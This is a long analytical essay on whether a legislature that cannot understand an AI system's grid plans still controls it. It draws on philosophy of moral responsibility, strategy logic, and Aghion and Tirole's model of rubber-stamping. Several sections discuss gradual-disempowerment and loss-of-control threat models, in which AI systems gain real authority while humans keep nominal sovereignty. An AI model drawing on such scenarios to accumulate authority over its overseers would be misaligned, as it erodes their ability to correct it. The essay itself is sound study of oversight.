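# Does a public that does not understand AI still control it?

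## What it means to decide without understanding

Democratic control of artificial intelligence is the idea that a public, or a body acting for it, should decide what AI systems do. This is difficult when the people with the right to decide cannot tell what effects their decisions will have. Suppose an elected assembly governs a country's electricity grid, and an AI system writes the plans that set where new lines go, which power stations run and when, and who loses supply first in a shortage. The members are free to approve a plan, reject it, or repeal one already in force. But no member can predict how a plan will affect prices or the risk of a blackout, explain why it takes the form it does, or say what other plans the system might have written. If they reject a plan, they are left with the old one or whatever the system writes next.

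Does this assembly control the grid? Part of the disagreement comes from the words.

### Authority, influence and control

Authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and the assembly has it in full. Authority is nominal when its holder does not determine what happens. For example, British tax officials collect revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in tax rates or spending.

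Influence means making a difference to an outcome, in any direction. The assembly also has some influence, because if it votes a plan down, the grid company builds different lines. But its members would have the same sort of influence if they voted by tossing a coin. Control means making a difference in a direction one has set, and the dispute is over what else it requires.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit (2013) builds a similar distinction into a theory of democracy. *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, argues that people control the state only if their influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. Influence without a direction would be merely "wayward". People can find a direction acceptable without having set it themselves. Members who could never have drawn up a grid plan might still be able to judge, after some years, whether they can accept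 where the plans have taken the country.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals that are within reach but not certain to come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. If the lights would stay on however an assembly voted, members who want them on get what they want without controlling it. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. An assembly could lose control over the route of every power line but keep control over whether the country burns coal. Whether it controls the grid may therefore have to be answered separately for each decision.

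### John and the treadmill

Moral philosophers have studied for decades the related question of what a person must know to deserve praise or blame for an act. They usually place two conditions on moral responsibility. The control condition requires that the person acted with enough freedom, and the epistemic condition requires that they were suitably aware of what they were doing, or could have been.

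*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains the epistemic condition with a case. John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John acted freely, whether he is to blame depends on what he was aware of.

Suppose he thought the button was a light switch. He had a great deal of influence over what happened to Mary, but no control over it in the sense given above, because he was trying to light a room. He still meets the control condition, which concerns whether he pressed the button freely, not whether he controlled the result. (Some philosophers hold that awareness is itself part of control.) The members of an assembly that votes without threats or bribes are in the same position. They act freely, and the open question is what they are aware of, for which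 there are four candidates.

One is the act itself, under a fitting description. John has to know that he is starting a treadmill with Mary on it, not just that he is pressing a button. Every member of the assembly knows that she is approving a grid plan, but that is like John knowing only that he is pressing a button. She may also be moving the risk of blackouts from the cities to the countryside without knowing it.

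Philosophers disagree about how far John must grasp the moral significance of his act. Some say he must believe that what he is doing is wrong. Others say he need only know what makes it wrong, which is that Mary will get hurt. Members of an assembly are well placed to make the moral judgement but badly placed to know the facts it depends on. They may hold firm views on who should bear the burden of a shortage without realising that the plan in front of them decides this.

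The requirement that someone be aware of the consequences is harder to define. Some philosophers think John must have believed that Mary might break her arm; others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. If a general belief is enough, any member of the assembly who knows that grid plans can cause blackouts has met the requirement, which sets the bar very low. If the belief must be specific, even a chamber full of engineers would often fail. *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that most writers require awareness that the act *raises* the risk of harm, because knowing only that harm is possible gives nobody a reason to take precautions. This seems the right test for a legislature, since knowing that any plan might fail doesn't help members choose between two plans.

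Many philosophers also hold John responsible for effects he could reasonably have been expected to foresee, even if he did not foresee them. By this standard, a careless legislature is responsible for more than it actually foresaw, but the assembly described here is not, because its members could not have foreseen a plan's effects however carefully they studied it.

The remaining candidate is awareness of alternatives. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that we can blame people only if they believed they had other options and understood what those options meant. Carolina Sartorio disagrees, arguing that a person can be to blame even if she knew she could not have done otherwise, as long as this knowledge played no part in her deliberation. The members of the assembly know that they can vote no but not what a no vote would mean, so they meet only the first of Levy's two conditions. The Internet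 Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists knowledge of how to perform the act. The members know how to pass a motion, but not how to make electricity cheaper.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. John may have thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign above the button that warned about the treadmill. The philosopher Holly Smith calls these "benighting acts", meaning acts by which people cause their own later ignorance. If John is to blame for one of them, most philosophers will also blame him for the resulting ignorance, and so for Mary's fall. Assemblies commit benighting acts too, when they cut their technical staff, waive a trial period, or let the last engineers who could read a plan retire without replacing them. The members can be to blame for that earlier decision, but that does not mean they are controlling the grid now. This is one reason to be careful about applying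 conclusions about responsibility to control.

A second reason is that John is one man, and philosophers have written little on the epistemic condition for groups, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One approach asks when a group, such as an assembly, can itself know or believe something. The other looks only at individuals. Seumas Miller, who takes the individualist side, holds members responsible for a joint result only if they correctly believe that their actions will together achieve an end they each have. A member who votes for a plan has that belief about passing the plan but not about lowering bills.

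### Three kinds of ignorance

People who complain that a legislature "doesn't understand" AI may mean that legislators cannot foresee what will happen, do not understand how the system works, or do not know whether it serves their aims.

A person may be able to predict what a system will do, explain how it works, or tell what it is meant to achieve, without being able to do all three. Most drivers know exactly what the brake pedal will do but could not describe the hydraulics. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere very well but cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon six weeks from now. A beginner who lets a strong chess program choose her moves can neither predict nor explain them, but she has excellent grounds for thinking that they are meant to win the game. A swindler's client may forecast next month's payment exactly and be quite wrong about whose interests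 the scheme serves.

The assembly has the first two failures by assumption, but it may or may not have the third. Members might have twenty years of plans that matched the priorities they had voted for, or they might have only the supplier's assurances, and most people would judge the two cases differently.

The remedies differ as well. A reliable forecast would tell members what a plan will do without telling them why, while a complete account of how the system works might still leave them unable to predict next winter's prices. Chin and colleagues allow for this by treating control as something that can fail at several separate points. Whoever is in control must be able to sense what is going on, decide what to do about it and intervene, and the parts of the system must have goals that fit the overall one. The assembly can intervene, since it can repeal. Its sensing is poor, because members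 will eventually notice high prices but will struggle to say which plan caused them. Better sensing would not by itself settle whether the system's goals fit theirs.

### Why the question arises for AI

Legislatures have always voted on things that most of their members could not understand, such as reactor designs and pension formulas, but some human expert could usually explain the proposal. With AI systems, there may no longer be such an expert. The usual hope is that this will not matter much as long as the systems act in our interests.

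This hope is technically called intent alignment. An AI system is aligned in this sense if it tries to do what the person or body it serves wants, however well it succeeds. A system that wrote a bad grid plan while honestly trying to carry out the assembly's wishes would count as aligned, even if it had misread them. If the grid system had this property, the third kind of ignorance would look fairly harmless, because the system would at least be trying to serve the members' aims, even though they might not know that it did.

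Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could still lose control of their societies even if no AI system disobeys anyone or seeks power. They argue that large institutions serve people because they depend on them. Firms need workers, states need productive citizens, and cultures need the people who carry them to stay alive and working. As AI systems become the more competitive choice for labour, decision-making, art and even companionship, those needs weaken, and so does the pressure on institutions to give people what they want. Losses of human influence in one area lead to losses in others. Their picture of the state is close to the assembly's situation: politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, while humans "nominally maintain sovereignty".

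One reason to take this seriously is that AI systems that are each aligned may still cause trouble as a collective, a point *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes in general terms. For example, one system might serve the assembly, others the individual power companies, and others the big factories. Each could do what its principal wants, and their bargaining could still produce a grid that nobody would have voted for.

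People can delegate decisions without giving up control. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), they routinely do so while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and the people in charge. They permanently lose effective influence while retaining formal authority only when they have no realistic way to regain that influence. The assembly can formally regain it through its power of repeal, but how realistic that is depends on whether anyone could still run the grid without the system.

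*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms behind the argument. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contends that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI after all or end with a few humans holding power. It argues that owners of capital would still receive income from it, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Heads of state with truthful AI advisers would see the danger coming and have every reason to cooperate against it. The essay adds that handing decisions to an aligned system might increase people's effective control, because the system would be better than they are at getting them what they want.

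This is a good reply to the claim that *everyone* loses power, but it does less to show that the public keeps it. Voters have no more control over a grid that serves a few owners and officials than over one that serves no one. The reply also leaves open whom the system is aligned with. It could be the members, the energy ministry as an institution, or the company that built it, and an assembly that cannot read the plans would have trouble telling which. The likelihood of gradual disempowerment is disputed, but intent alignment concerns whether a system does what those it serves intend, so establishing that a system is aligned does not establish which body controls the outcome.

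There are five main views on whether the assembly is still in control. The first is that control includes knowledge, so members who cannot foresee what they are approving have authority in name only. The second is that the assembly is in control as long as the grid responds to the public's reasons, regardless of how much the members understand. The third is that someone, not necessarily a member, must understand the system and their own responsibility for it on the public's behalf. The fourth is that the assembly keeps control if its trust in the system is well founded, but loses it by deferring blindly. The fifth is that the right to make a decision and to reverse it is all the control anyone needs.

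## The view that control includes knowledge

Most philosophers treat control and awareness as separate conditions on moral responsibility. A minority hold that awareness is part of control, so that people control an outcome only if they know something about how their choices affect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists Alfred Mele, Neil Levy, and Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless among them. If they are right, the assembly that votes on grid plans whose effects it cannot predict has authority and influence, but no control over prices or blackouts. These philosophers were writing about blame, but logicians who study games have reached much the same view without mentioning it.

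### Kit and the kitten

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who developed one of the leading theories of control, argue that control and knowledge are separate requirements for blame. In a case like the one they use, Kit, who is sober, slowly backs his car out of his garage and kills a kitten that was lying where he could not see it. They say Kit was in control of the car but is not to blame, because he did not know about the kitten.

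Mele (2010), in *Moral responsibility for actions*, doubts that the case shows the need for a separate requirement of knowledge. Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, sets out Mele's argument in order to reject it. Kit freely pressed the pedal and freely moved the car, but it sounds wrong to say that he freely killed the kitten. Mele then uses a principle he finds in Fischer and Ravizza's own work, that every free action is intentional. Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote the classic modern study of intention, held that people who do something intentionally know they are doing it. Together these imply that a person does something freely only if she knows she is doing it. Kit did not know that he was running over a kitten, so on this argument he did not do it freely, which is enough to excuse him and makes a separate requirement of knowledge unnecessary.

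Mele claims only that Fischer and Ravizza have not shown the two sets of requirements to be different, and he mentions a case in which someone seems to act freely without acting intentionally, which would refute the first step of the argument. Even so, the verdict on Kit seems right, since hardly anyone would say that he controlled whether the kitten lived. By the same reasoning, members of the assembly freely raise their hands and freely pass a motion. But if the plan moves the risk of blackouts from the cities to the countryside, they moved that risk only in the way that Kit killed the kitten, without knowing they were doing it.

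### The argument from luck

In Levy's example, a grandfather gives Betty peanut butter for lunch. Nobody has told him she is allergic, he has no reason to suspect it, and she ends up in the emergency room. Levy says the grandfather had no control over her reaction, and would have had it only if he had known about the allergy. Levy describes the epistemic condition as "built right into" the control condition.

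Levy's explanation of why a missing fact would take away control draws on his account of luck. In *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck*, Levy (2019) counts an event as lucky or unlucky for someone if it matters to her, she has no direct control over it, and it could easily have failed to happen. "Easily" means that it fails to happen in a large enough share of the possible situations that differ only trivially from the actual one. It would be circular to argue that an ignorant assembly's successes are outside its control because they are lucky, since lack of control is already part of the definition of luck.

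A better version of the argument starts from the premise that to control an outcome, people have to be able to guide their choices towards it. They do this by reasoning about things they are aware of. As Levy argues in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, nobody can deliberately follow a reason she does not know she has. Suppose that rejecting a certain plan would make electricity cheaper, but no member knows this. The effect on prices can't be among their reasons for voting no. If they do vote no, something else explains it, such as a good speech or a quarrel between two parties, and without that they would have voted yes. Prices then fall, but not because the members guided their choices towards that outcome.

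This argument works best when the outcome could easily have been different. Levy himself describes a case where it could not. Newt drives recklessly down a crowded high street on the morning of a parade and hits Hedgehog. She did not control the fact that she hit someone, but it was not bad luck either, since anyone who drives like that through a crowd will probably hit somebody. Similarly, if a very reliable grid system wrote plans that nearly always made electricity cheaper, falling prices would not be a matter of luck for assembly members who always voted yes. The argument from luck could not then settle whether those members controlled the fall in prices.

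People can also gain control by luck. According to Bailey's review of Levy's *Hard Luck*, Levy answers the philosopher Jennifer Lackey by distinguishing luck in being able to exercise control from luck in exercising it. An assembly might discover by chance that one of its new members can read the plans. If she tells her colleagues what each plan will do, they have real control over the grid, even though they gained it by luck.

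Nelkin and Rickless examine control through cases of forgetting. The philosopher Randolph Clarke imagines that he has promised his wife to buy milk on the way home, gets distracted, and drives past the shop. Clarke says it remained up to him whether he got the milk. In a review of Clarke's *Omissions*, Nelkin and Rickless ask in what sense it was up to him, given that he never thought of the milk. He had the general ability to stop at shops, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they do not consider a general ability a robust enough form of control to justify blame. In *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* (2017), they propose that such people are responsible only if they had an earlier opportunity to avoid the lapse and were aware in a general way that they risked it.

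This requires less than Levy does. A man who knows that he tends to forget errands can set a reminder without knowing which errand he will forget. The assembly's problem is harder to solve this way. Its members know in general that they may approve a bad plan. They also have the general ability to cast the vote that would keep the lights on, since they can vote yes or no, but they don't know which vote that is.

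### Strategies that a player can follow

Logicians can describe this situation precisely, mainly with alternating-time temporal logic. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman presented this logic in 2002 to describe what players in a game, or components of a computer system, can bring about. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) is part of a large body of later work on players who cannot see everything.

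In this logic, a strategy is a rule that assigns an act to every possible history of the game. A strategy wins if following it achieves the player's goal whatever the other players do. In the basic version of the logic, players can see the whole state of the game, so any such rule counts as a strategy.

This is far too generous for players with imperfect information. "Approve the plan if it is a good one, and otherwise reject it" would count as a winning strategy for the assembly, though its members have no way to follow it. Logicians therefore admit only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same act in any two situations that the player cannot tell apart. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) formally requires that if player *a* cannot distinguish the history λ from the history λ′, then her strategy *F* must satisfy *F*(λ) = *F*(λ′). Members who can count pages could follow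 the rule "Approve any plan of fewer than two hundred pages", so it is a uniform strategy for them, though probably a bad one.

A burglar in front of a combination safe shows what difference this makes. There are three things that might be true of her.

A burglar *has* a winning strategy if some series of turns she could make would open the safe. Any burglar with enough time to turn the dial therefore has one for any working safe.

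She *knows that* a winning strategy exists if each situation she cannot rule out has a strategy that works in it, even if the strategy differs between situations. She knows this if she is sure that the lock works. If she cannot rule out that the lock has rusted solid, she may have a winning strategy without knowing that one exists.

A person *knows which* strategy wins if a single strategy works in every situation she cannot rule out. A burglar trying to open a safe meets this condition only if she has learned the combination.

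The last two conditions differ only in the order of "every" and "some". Here *s*′ stands for any state that the player cannot tell from the actual one. The player knows that a winning strategy exists if, for every *s*′, some *F* wins from *s*′. The player knows which strategy it is if some *F* wins from every *s*′. Logicians call a strategy that wins from every *s*′ strongly uniform, and one that only has to win from the actual state weakly uniform. On the view that control includes knowledge, control requires a strongly uniform strategy.

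The weak version is very easy to satisfy, as a step in a proof in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2018) shows. If the start of the game and what everyone else will do are fixed, then whatever a player who sees everything could achieve, a player who sees less could also achieve with some uniform strategy. That strategy copies the well-informed player's moves along the path the game will actually take and uses any fixed act everywhere else. So for any run of past plans, some sequence of votes would have turned out as well as an expert's, just as everyone who buys a lottery ticket could have picked the winning numbers.

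### Two buttons

Suppose the members want fewer blackouts and have two buttons, one to approve a plan and one to reject it. The grid is in one of two equally likely states. In the first, approving the plan will reduce blackouts and rejecting it will increase them. In the second, the effects are reversed. The members cannot tell which state the grid is in, so they know that one of the buttons will reduce blackouts but not which one.

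Their chance of success is still 1/2. If they always approve, they succeed in one state and fail in the other, as they do if they always reject. Choosing at random doesn't help, because if they approve with probability *p*, they succeed with probability *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2, which is 1/2 for any *p*. Over ten votes with independent hidden states, their chance of getting all ten right is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. On average they will get five right, so an assembly that is satisfied in hindsight with half of its decisions has no grounds for thinking that it steered any of them.

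The members have a great deal of influence, because in either state the number of blackouts depends entirely on which button they press. But if a hostile power bribed them all to cause as many blackouts as possible, their chance of reducing blackouts would still be exactly 1/2, because they know no more about how to cause blackouts than about how to prevent them. Their aims therefore make no difference to the outcome, which seems a good reason to deny that they have control in the sense of making a difference in a direction one has set.

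Small changes to the example can restore control. If the hidden state stayed the same for all ten votes and the members could see each result, they would learn from the first vote which button was right and succeed at least nine times out of ten. In the logic's terms, they could now tell the two histories apart, so a uniform strategy could assign them different actions. Learning from earlier results is harder on the real grid, because demand and weather change between plans.

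Partial knowledge helps more the more reliable it is. If a warning light were right 80 percent of the time, members who followed it would have an 80 percent chance of getting each vote right and about an 11 percent chance of getting all ten right. If it were right 99 percent of the time, their chance of getting all ten right would be about 90 percent. Barber (2021), in *On a neglected feature of moral agency*, argues that knowledge increases a person's control, and that people can use the control they have to acquire more knowledge. An assembly could do this by trying out a plan in one small region before adopting it everywhere.

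### What changes when members pool what they know

Suppose that demand for electricity is about to grow in either the north or the south, and that the plan strengthens the lines in only one region. Members should approve it if the two regions match and reject it if they don't. All four combinations are equally likely. One member, from a family of builders, knows where demand will grow. Another, a former surveyor, has worked out which lines the plan will strengthen.

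Neither can do better than a coin toss. Suppose the builder knows that demand will grow in the north. The plan may serve the north or the south, so the right vote is equally likely to be yes or no. The surveyor has the same problem. If they talk for a minute, both will know how to vote, and their chance of success will rise from 1/2 to 1.

Logicians call what the two know between them distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact holds in every state consistent with the members' combined information. Suppose the plan serves the north and demand will grow there. The builder knows where demand will grow but not which region the plan serves, while the surveyor knows which region the plan serves but not where demand will grow. Their combined information rules out every state except the actual one, in which a yes vote works.

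The standard definition of a strongly uniform strategy for a group does not account for this. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* states that a group's strategy must work from every state that at least one member cannot rule out. The builder's doubt and the surveyor's doubt both count, so the pair has no winning strategy until they have spoken. The definition seems right for a secret ballot without a debate, but too strict for a parliament that holds hearings. The paper also notes that when more than three players with perfect memories are involved, no general procedure can decide what such groups can bring about, so even someone with a full description of the game may be unable to work out who could win it.

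In the assembly example, no *member* can predict what a plan will do, but the members might be able to do so together. A legislature of several hundred people includes farmers, accountants and former mayors, and a good committee might learn a surprising amount from them. But pooling only combines knowledge that somebody already has. If a plan's effects depend on a calculation that nobody in the chamber can follow, pooling everyone's information does not rule out any of the outcomes that matter.

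### Should the two conditions stay apart?

Montminy replies that Mele and Levy looked at the wrong act. Grandfather did not freely make Betty ill, but he freely served her peanut butter. He knew that he was serving it, so he met every requirement for acting freely. Serving it was wrong because she was allergic, but he is blameless because he did not know this. So some of the knowledge required for blame lies outside the control condition, and the two conditions are different after all.

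This is a convincing account of blame, but it does very little to show that the assembly has control. Montminy agrees that Kit did not freely kill the kitten. Both sides can say that the members freely approve a plan but do not freely move the blackouts to the countryside. They differ over how to classify the excuse. Montminy also grants Levy the weaker claim that control requires demanding epistemic conditions, which is enough for the case against the assembly.

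Fischer and Ravizza keep the control and knowledge conditions separate because they define control as acting from one's own capacity to respond to reasons. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Neal Tognazzini (2009) apply both conditions to Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives, and runs over a pedestrian. They ask whether he controlled his drinking and, separately, whether he was in a position to know where it might lead. As with John's unread booklet, the answers affect whether he is to blame, but they do not mean he was in control of the car when he hit the pedestrian.

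A more serious disagreement comes from philosophers who think that people control whatever they had the ability and opportunity to get right. Fernando Rudy argues that the usual accounts of culpable ignorance define control too narrowly, and that people can directly control their own ignorance. On this view, a member who leaves an engineer's warning unopened on her desk would be in control of what follows. Levy denies this because he thinks it is a matter of chance whether a neglected fact comes to mind. The two sides would judge lazy legislatures very differently. But diligence would not help the members in the grid example, so Rudy's view does not obviously give them any more control.

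### Drivers, patients and voters

If people controlled only what they fully understood, nobody would control anything. Levy comes close to accepting this. According to Bailey, Levy argues in *Hard Luck* that the epistemic conditions on control are "so demanding that they are rarely satisfied", and concludes that nobody is ever morally responsible. Bailey suspects that Levy's standards are too high. One of them is that people are responsible for doing one thing *rather than* another, and that they have no responsibility at all if luck is an essential part of why they did one and not the other. Bailey sees no obvious reason to accept this, and it would be even odder as a requirement for control. A driver who brakes in time partly because the road is dry is still in control of the car.

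Levy also thinks that when people have good but not decisive reasons on both sides, trivial features of their surroundings determine what they choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some theories of free will treat such torn decisions as the clearest cases of control. The assembly's case doesn't depend on this dispute. A person torn between two jobs knows roughly what each would be like, while the assembly's members don't know what they are choosing between and may not be torn at all.

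Without Levy's stricter requirements, the view handles ordinary drivers well. A driver who knows nothing about hydraulics still knows which pedal to press, and pressing it stops the car in almost every situation she can't distinguish from her own. Taken literally, the logical test would imply that she doesn't control the car, because she can't rule out that a brake line snapped overnight. The test therefore has to allow for probabilities, and no particular success rate is the natural point at which control begins. But there is a natural zero, the success rate of someone who chooses without any information. In the two-button example that rate is 1/2, and the members do no better.

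Patients are a closer parallel to the assembly. Suppose a woman has a 90 percent chance of recovering if she has an operation and a 10 percent chance if she does not. She couldn't name the artery involved, but she knows which choice gives her the better chance, so she has a good deal of control over her prospects. Unlike the members of the assembly, she has figures to go on, but they came from her surgeon, so her control is only as good as her reasons for believing him.

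The hardest case for this view is voters. Someone who wants cheaper electricity but can't tell which party would provide it is much like the member in front of the two buttons. The view implies that such voters do not control energy prices by voting. To use this as a refutation, critics would first have to show that uninformed voters do control policy, which is much less obvious than that drivers control cars. Whether they do depends partly on how elections work in practice.

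### How much the assembly would have to know

A further question is how detailed the required knowledge must be. The same question arose about John, who might have had to foresee a broken arm or only some injury. In *The Epistemic Condition*, Miller describes a case where general foresight seems to be enough for blame. Tamias, a bookkeeper, notices suspicious entries in his spreadsheets and decides not to look into them. He is in fact helping to hide human trafficking. He could not have guessed that, but he could have foreseen that he might be hiding some kind of crime.

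The goal can determine how much detail members need to know to have control. They need to know which of their options leads in the direction they have set. If an assembly has resolved to make household electricity cheaper without more blackouts, its members need to know which vote would do this, but they can leave the routes of power lines to others. An assembly that cares about a particular valley would also need to know whether the plan puts pylons there.

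This makes control depend on how ambitious the goal is. The members can make sure that no plan comes into force without a majority vote, and they know exactly how. If rejecting a plan reliably left the old one in place, they could also keep the grid roughly as it is, with prices and faults they have lived with for years. These are real forms of control and may be worth having. But members can't gain more control over the grid by describing their aims so vaguely that any vote would achieve them.

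The knowledge this view requires is narrower than understanding. If an inspector put a green stamp on every plan that would reduce blackouts, and the members had good reason to rely on it, they could approve the stamped plans and reject the rest. That would be a uniform winning strategy, even though they could not explain any of the plans and might be wrong about how a plan would affect prices. If the stamp were accurate but they had no reason to think so, they would have a winning strategy without knowing which one it was. In the example as it stands, the members have no stamp or equivalent, so they control whether a plan becomes law but have no more control over blackouts and prices than they would by tossing a coin.

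## The view that uninformed authority is only nominal

Sociologists and economists who study organisations usually argue that the power to decide passes to whoever has the information, even though the right to decide stays where it was. On this view the assembly's authority is nominal, and the AI system, or whoever controls it, determines most of what happens to the grid.

### Weber on politicians and officials

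In *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of his posthumous *Economy and Society*, the sociologist Max Weber compared a politician in charge of trained officials to a "dilettante" facing an expert. He thought this was true under any form of government, whether the officials served a king, an elected president, a parliament that can vote down ministers, or a whole people with the right to hold referendums and remove officials.

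One of Weber's examples is Frederick the Great, the absolute ruler of Prussia, who issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom. His officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur, and the decrees had no effect. Weber thought absolute monarchs often had less power over their officials than constitutional kings did, because they learned about the officials' work only from the officials themselves. A constitutional king could also learn about it from people who criticised the officials in public.

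Officials protect their advantage with secrecy. According to Weber, they resist a parliament's attempts to gather expert knowledge through its own inquiries, because a poorly informed parliament is powerless. AI systems could leave a parliament just as badly informed without any secrecy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that if AI systems come to write and interpret laws, the law may become so complex that people find it hard to deal with directly. A committee can order an official to hand over a file, but a grid plan published in full may still make no sense to any of its members.

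Weber did not think that being indispensable makes anyone powerful. Slaves had no power even in economies that ran on their labour. He also pointed out that a well-organised civil service will work for anyone who controls the top of it, so an occupying army needs to replace only the most senior officials. A country may therefore be unable to run its grid without an AI system, but that doesn't show that the system decides anything. For the system to have power, the information it has and the assembly lacks would also have to matter.

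### A model of rubber-stamping

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this idea mathematically in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal, such as a company's board, has formal authority, and an agent, such as a manager, works for the principal.

The principal and the agent have at least three possible projects, which look the same at first. One would bring the principal her highest profit, *B*, and one would bring the agent his largest private benefit, such as an easier job or better career prospects. For each of them at least one project would be a disaster, so neither wants to choose blindly. If they do nothing, both get zero.

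The principal and the agent then both try to find out what the projects are worth. The principal learns everything with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns everything with probability *e*. Each can raise their probability by working harder, and the principal's effort reduces her payoff by *g*(*E*).

The congruence parameter α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the agent's interests fit the principal's. If the agent's favourite project goes ahead, the principal's expected benefit is α*B*. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that the principal and the agent prefer the same one.

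A principal who is informed picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite. She could pick a different project at random and risk a disaster, or reject everything and get zero. Approving his proposal gives her α*B* on average, which is more than zero, so she approves it. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. It is the best she can do with what she knows, and it gives the agent real authority even though he has no formal authority at all. If neither of them is informed, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

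*u* = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

The first term covers the cases she decides herself, and the second covers the cases where she approves what the agent wants.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested a version of this model on volunteers in Zurich, most of them students. Each pair saw 36 cards on a screen. One card lay face up and paid both players 10 points. Of the 35 hidden cards, one paid the principal 40 points, another paid the agent 40, and each of these also paid the other player 20 or 35. The rest paid nothing. Principals who had learned where the cards were always chose their own best card. Uninformed principals followed the agent's recommendation 94.1 percent of the time. This is good evidence that people rubber-stamp recommendations when the model's assumptions hold, but the principals knew that an informed agent's favourite card would pay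 them at least twice as much as the face-up card, and legislators rarely have that kind of guarantee.

### The assembly in numbers

In the assembly example, no member can predict what a plan will do, so *E* is zero. Suppose instead that one plan in twenty is simple enough for the members to predict its effects, which makes *E* 0.05. The AI system is informed 90 percent of the time, so *e* is 0.9, and the best possible plan is worth 100 to the assembly.

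The assembly then settles 5 percent of cases. The AI system is informed in nine out of ten of the other cases, so it settles 85.5 percent of the total (0.95 × 0.9). In the remaining 9.5 percent, neither is informed and nothing happens. *E* would have to be about 47 percent for the assembly to settle as many cases as the AI system.

Before subtracting the cost of effort, the assembly's payoff is 5 + 85.5α, which is 73.4 if α is 0.8 and 30.65 if α is 0.3. Even at 0.3, the members are right to approve plans they don't understand, since rejecting them all would leave the assembly with a payoff of only 5. A better-aligned system, with α at 0.8 instead of 0.3, would more than double the assembly's payoff. But it would still settle 85.5 percent of cases, because that share doesn't depend on α.

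Better alignment could even reduce the assembly's share, because it gives members less reason to study the plans. An informed assembly gets 100, while an uninformed one can expect *e*α*B*, which is 27 if α is 0.3 and 72 if α is 0.8. Becoming informed therefore gains the assembly 73 in the first case and 28 in the second. If the effort of learning rises with the square of *E*, an assembly that would choose to understand 5 percent of a badly aligned system's plans would choose to understand about 1.9 percent of a well-aligned system's plans.

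To see how much the vote is worth in the model, suppose the assembly gave it up and let the AI system choose. The system would pick its own favourite whenever it was informed, and would follow the assembly's suggestion when only the assembly was informed.

| | α = 0.8 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the assembly keeps the vote | 73.4 | 30.65 |
| Payoff if the AI system decides | 72.5 | 27.5 |
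| Value of the vote | 0.9 | 3.15 |

The vote is worth so little because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, formal authority makes a difference only when both sides are informed, which happens here in 4.5 percent of cases. If *E* is zero, as in the original example, the vote is worth nothing. These figures assume that the AI system's favourite plans are never terrible for the assembly. If some were, the power to stop one in the few cases where members understood it could be worth a great deal.

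People may want to keep the right to decide even when it is worth very little. In the Zurich experiment, when principals could expect to earn more by handing the decision to the agent, they did so only about 40 percent of the time. Fehr and colleagues found that principals particularly disliked being overruled. An assembly's determination to keep its vote is therefore weak evidence that the vote gives it control.

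A right of approval can also do harm. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, ran a field experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, that shifted authority over purchases from the monitors who approved them to the officials who made them. The officials then paid 9 percent less for goods of the same quality. Prices fell most where the monitors had been delaying approvals until the end of the financial year. Those monitors did influence prices, but they raised them, which the government presumably did not want.

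### Overload, urgency and too many superiors

Aghion and Tirole list several things that shift real authority to the agent even when the principal keeps the right to decide. One is overload. The more decisions the principal must make, the less attention she can give each and the more bad projects she endorses. A legislature that votes on hospitals, pensions and defence as well as the grid has this problem, and so does the electorate that chose it.

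Urgent decisions have the same effect. Suppose that the ideal grid plan is worth 100 a month, and that each month of investigation gives the assembly a 10 percent chance of finding it. The plan on offer would be in use for a year. If α is 0.8, a month's delay loses 80. Finding the ideal plan would gain 20 a month for twelve months, or 240, and a 10 percent chance of that is worth 24. The members should therefore approve the plan at once. If α is 0.3, the delay loses 30 and the chance is worth 84, so they should investigate. But if conditions change so fast that any plan is out of date in four months, the chance is worth only 28, and they should again approve without investigating. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that AI will increase this pressure, because once AI-run operations set the pace, people will need more AI to keep up.

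Having many superiors can also weaken supervision. If *n* people share the benefit of a good decision equally, each receives only 1/*n* of the benefit produced by her own effort to study it, and each may hope that someone else will do the work.

The economist Anthony Downs explained in *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957) why an electorate is an extreme case of this. Information is worth getting only if its benefit outweighs what a voter gives up to get it, which is mainly time. Suppose the better of two parties would be worth $1,000 more to her than the other. If her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, finding out which party is better is worth a tenth of a cent. Downs concluded that most citizens have no good reason to learn more about politics than they pick up without effort, in conversation or from the radio in the car. Later writers call this rational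 ignorance.

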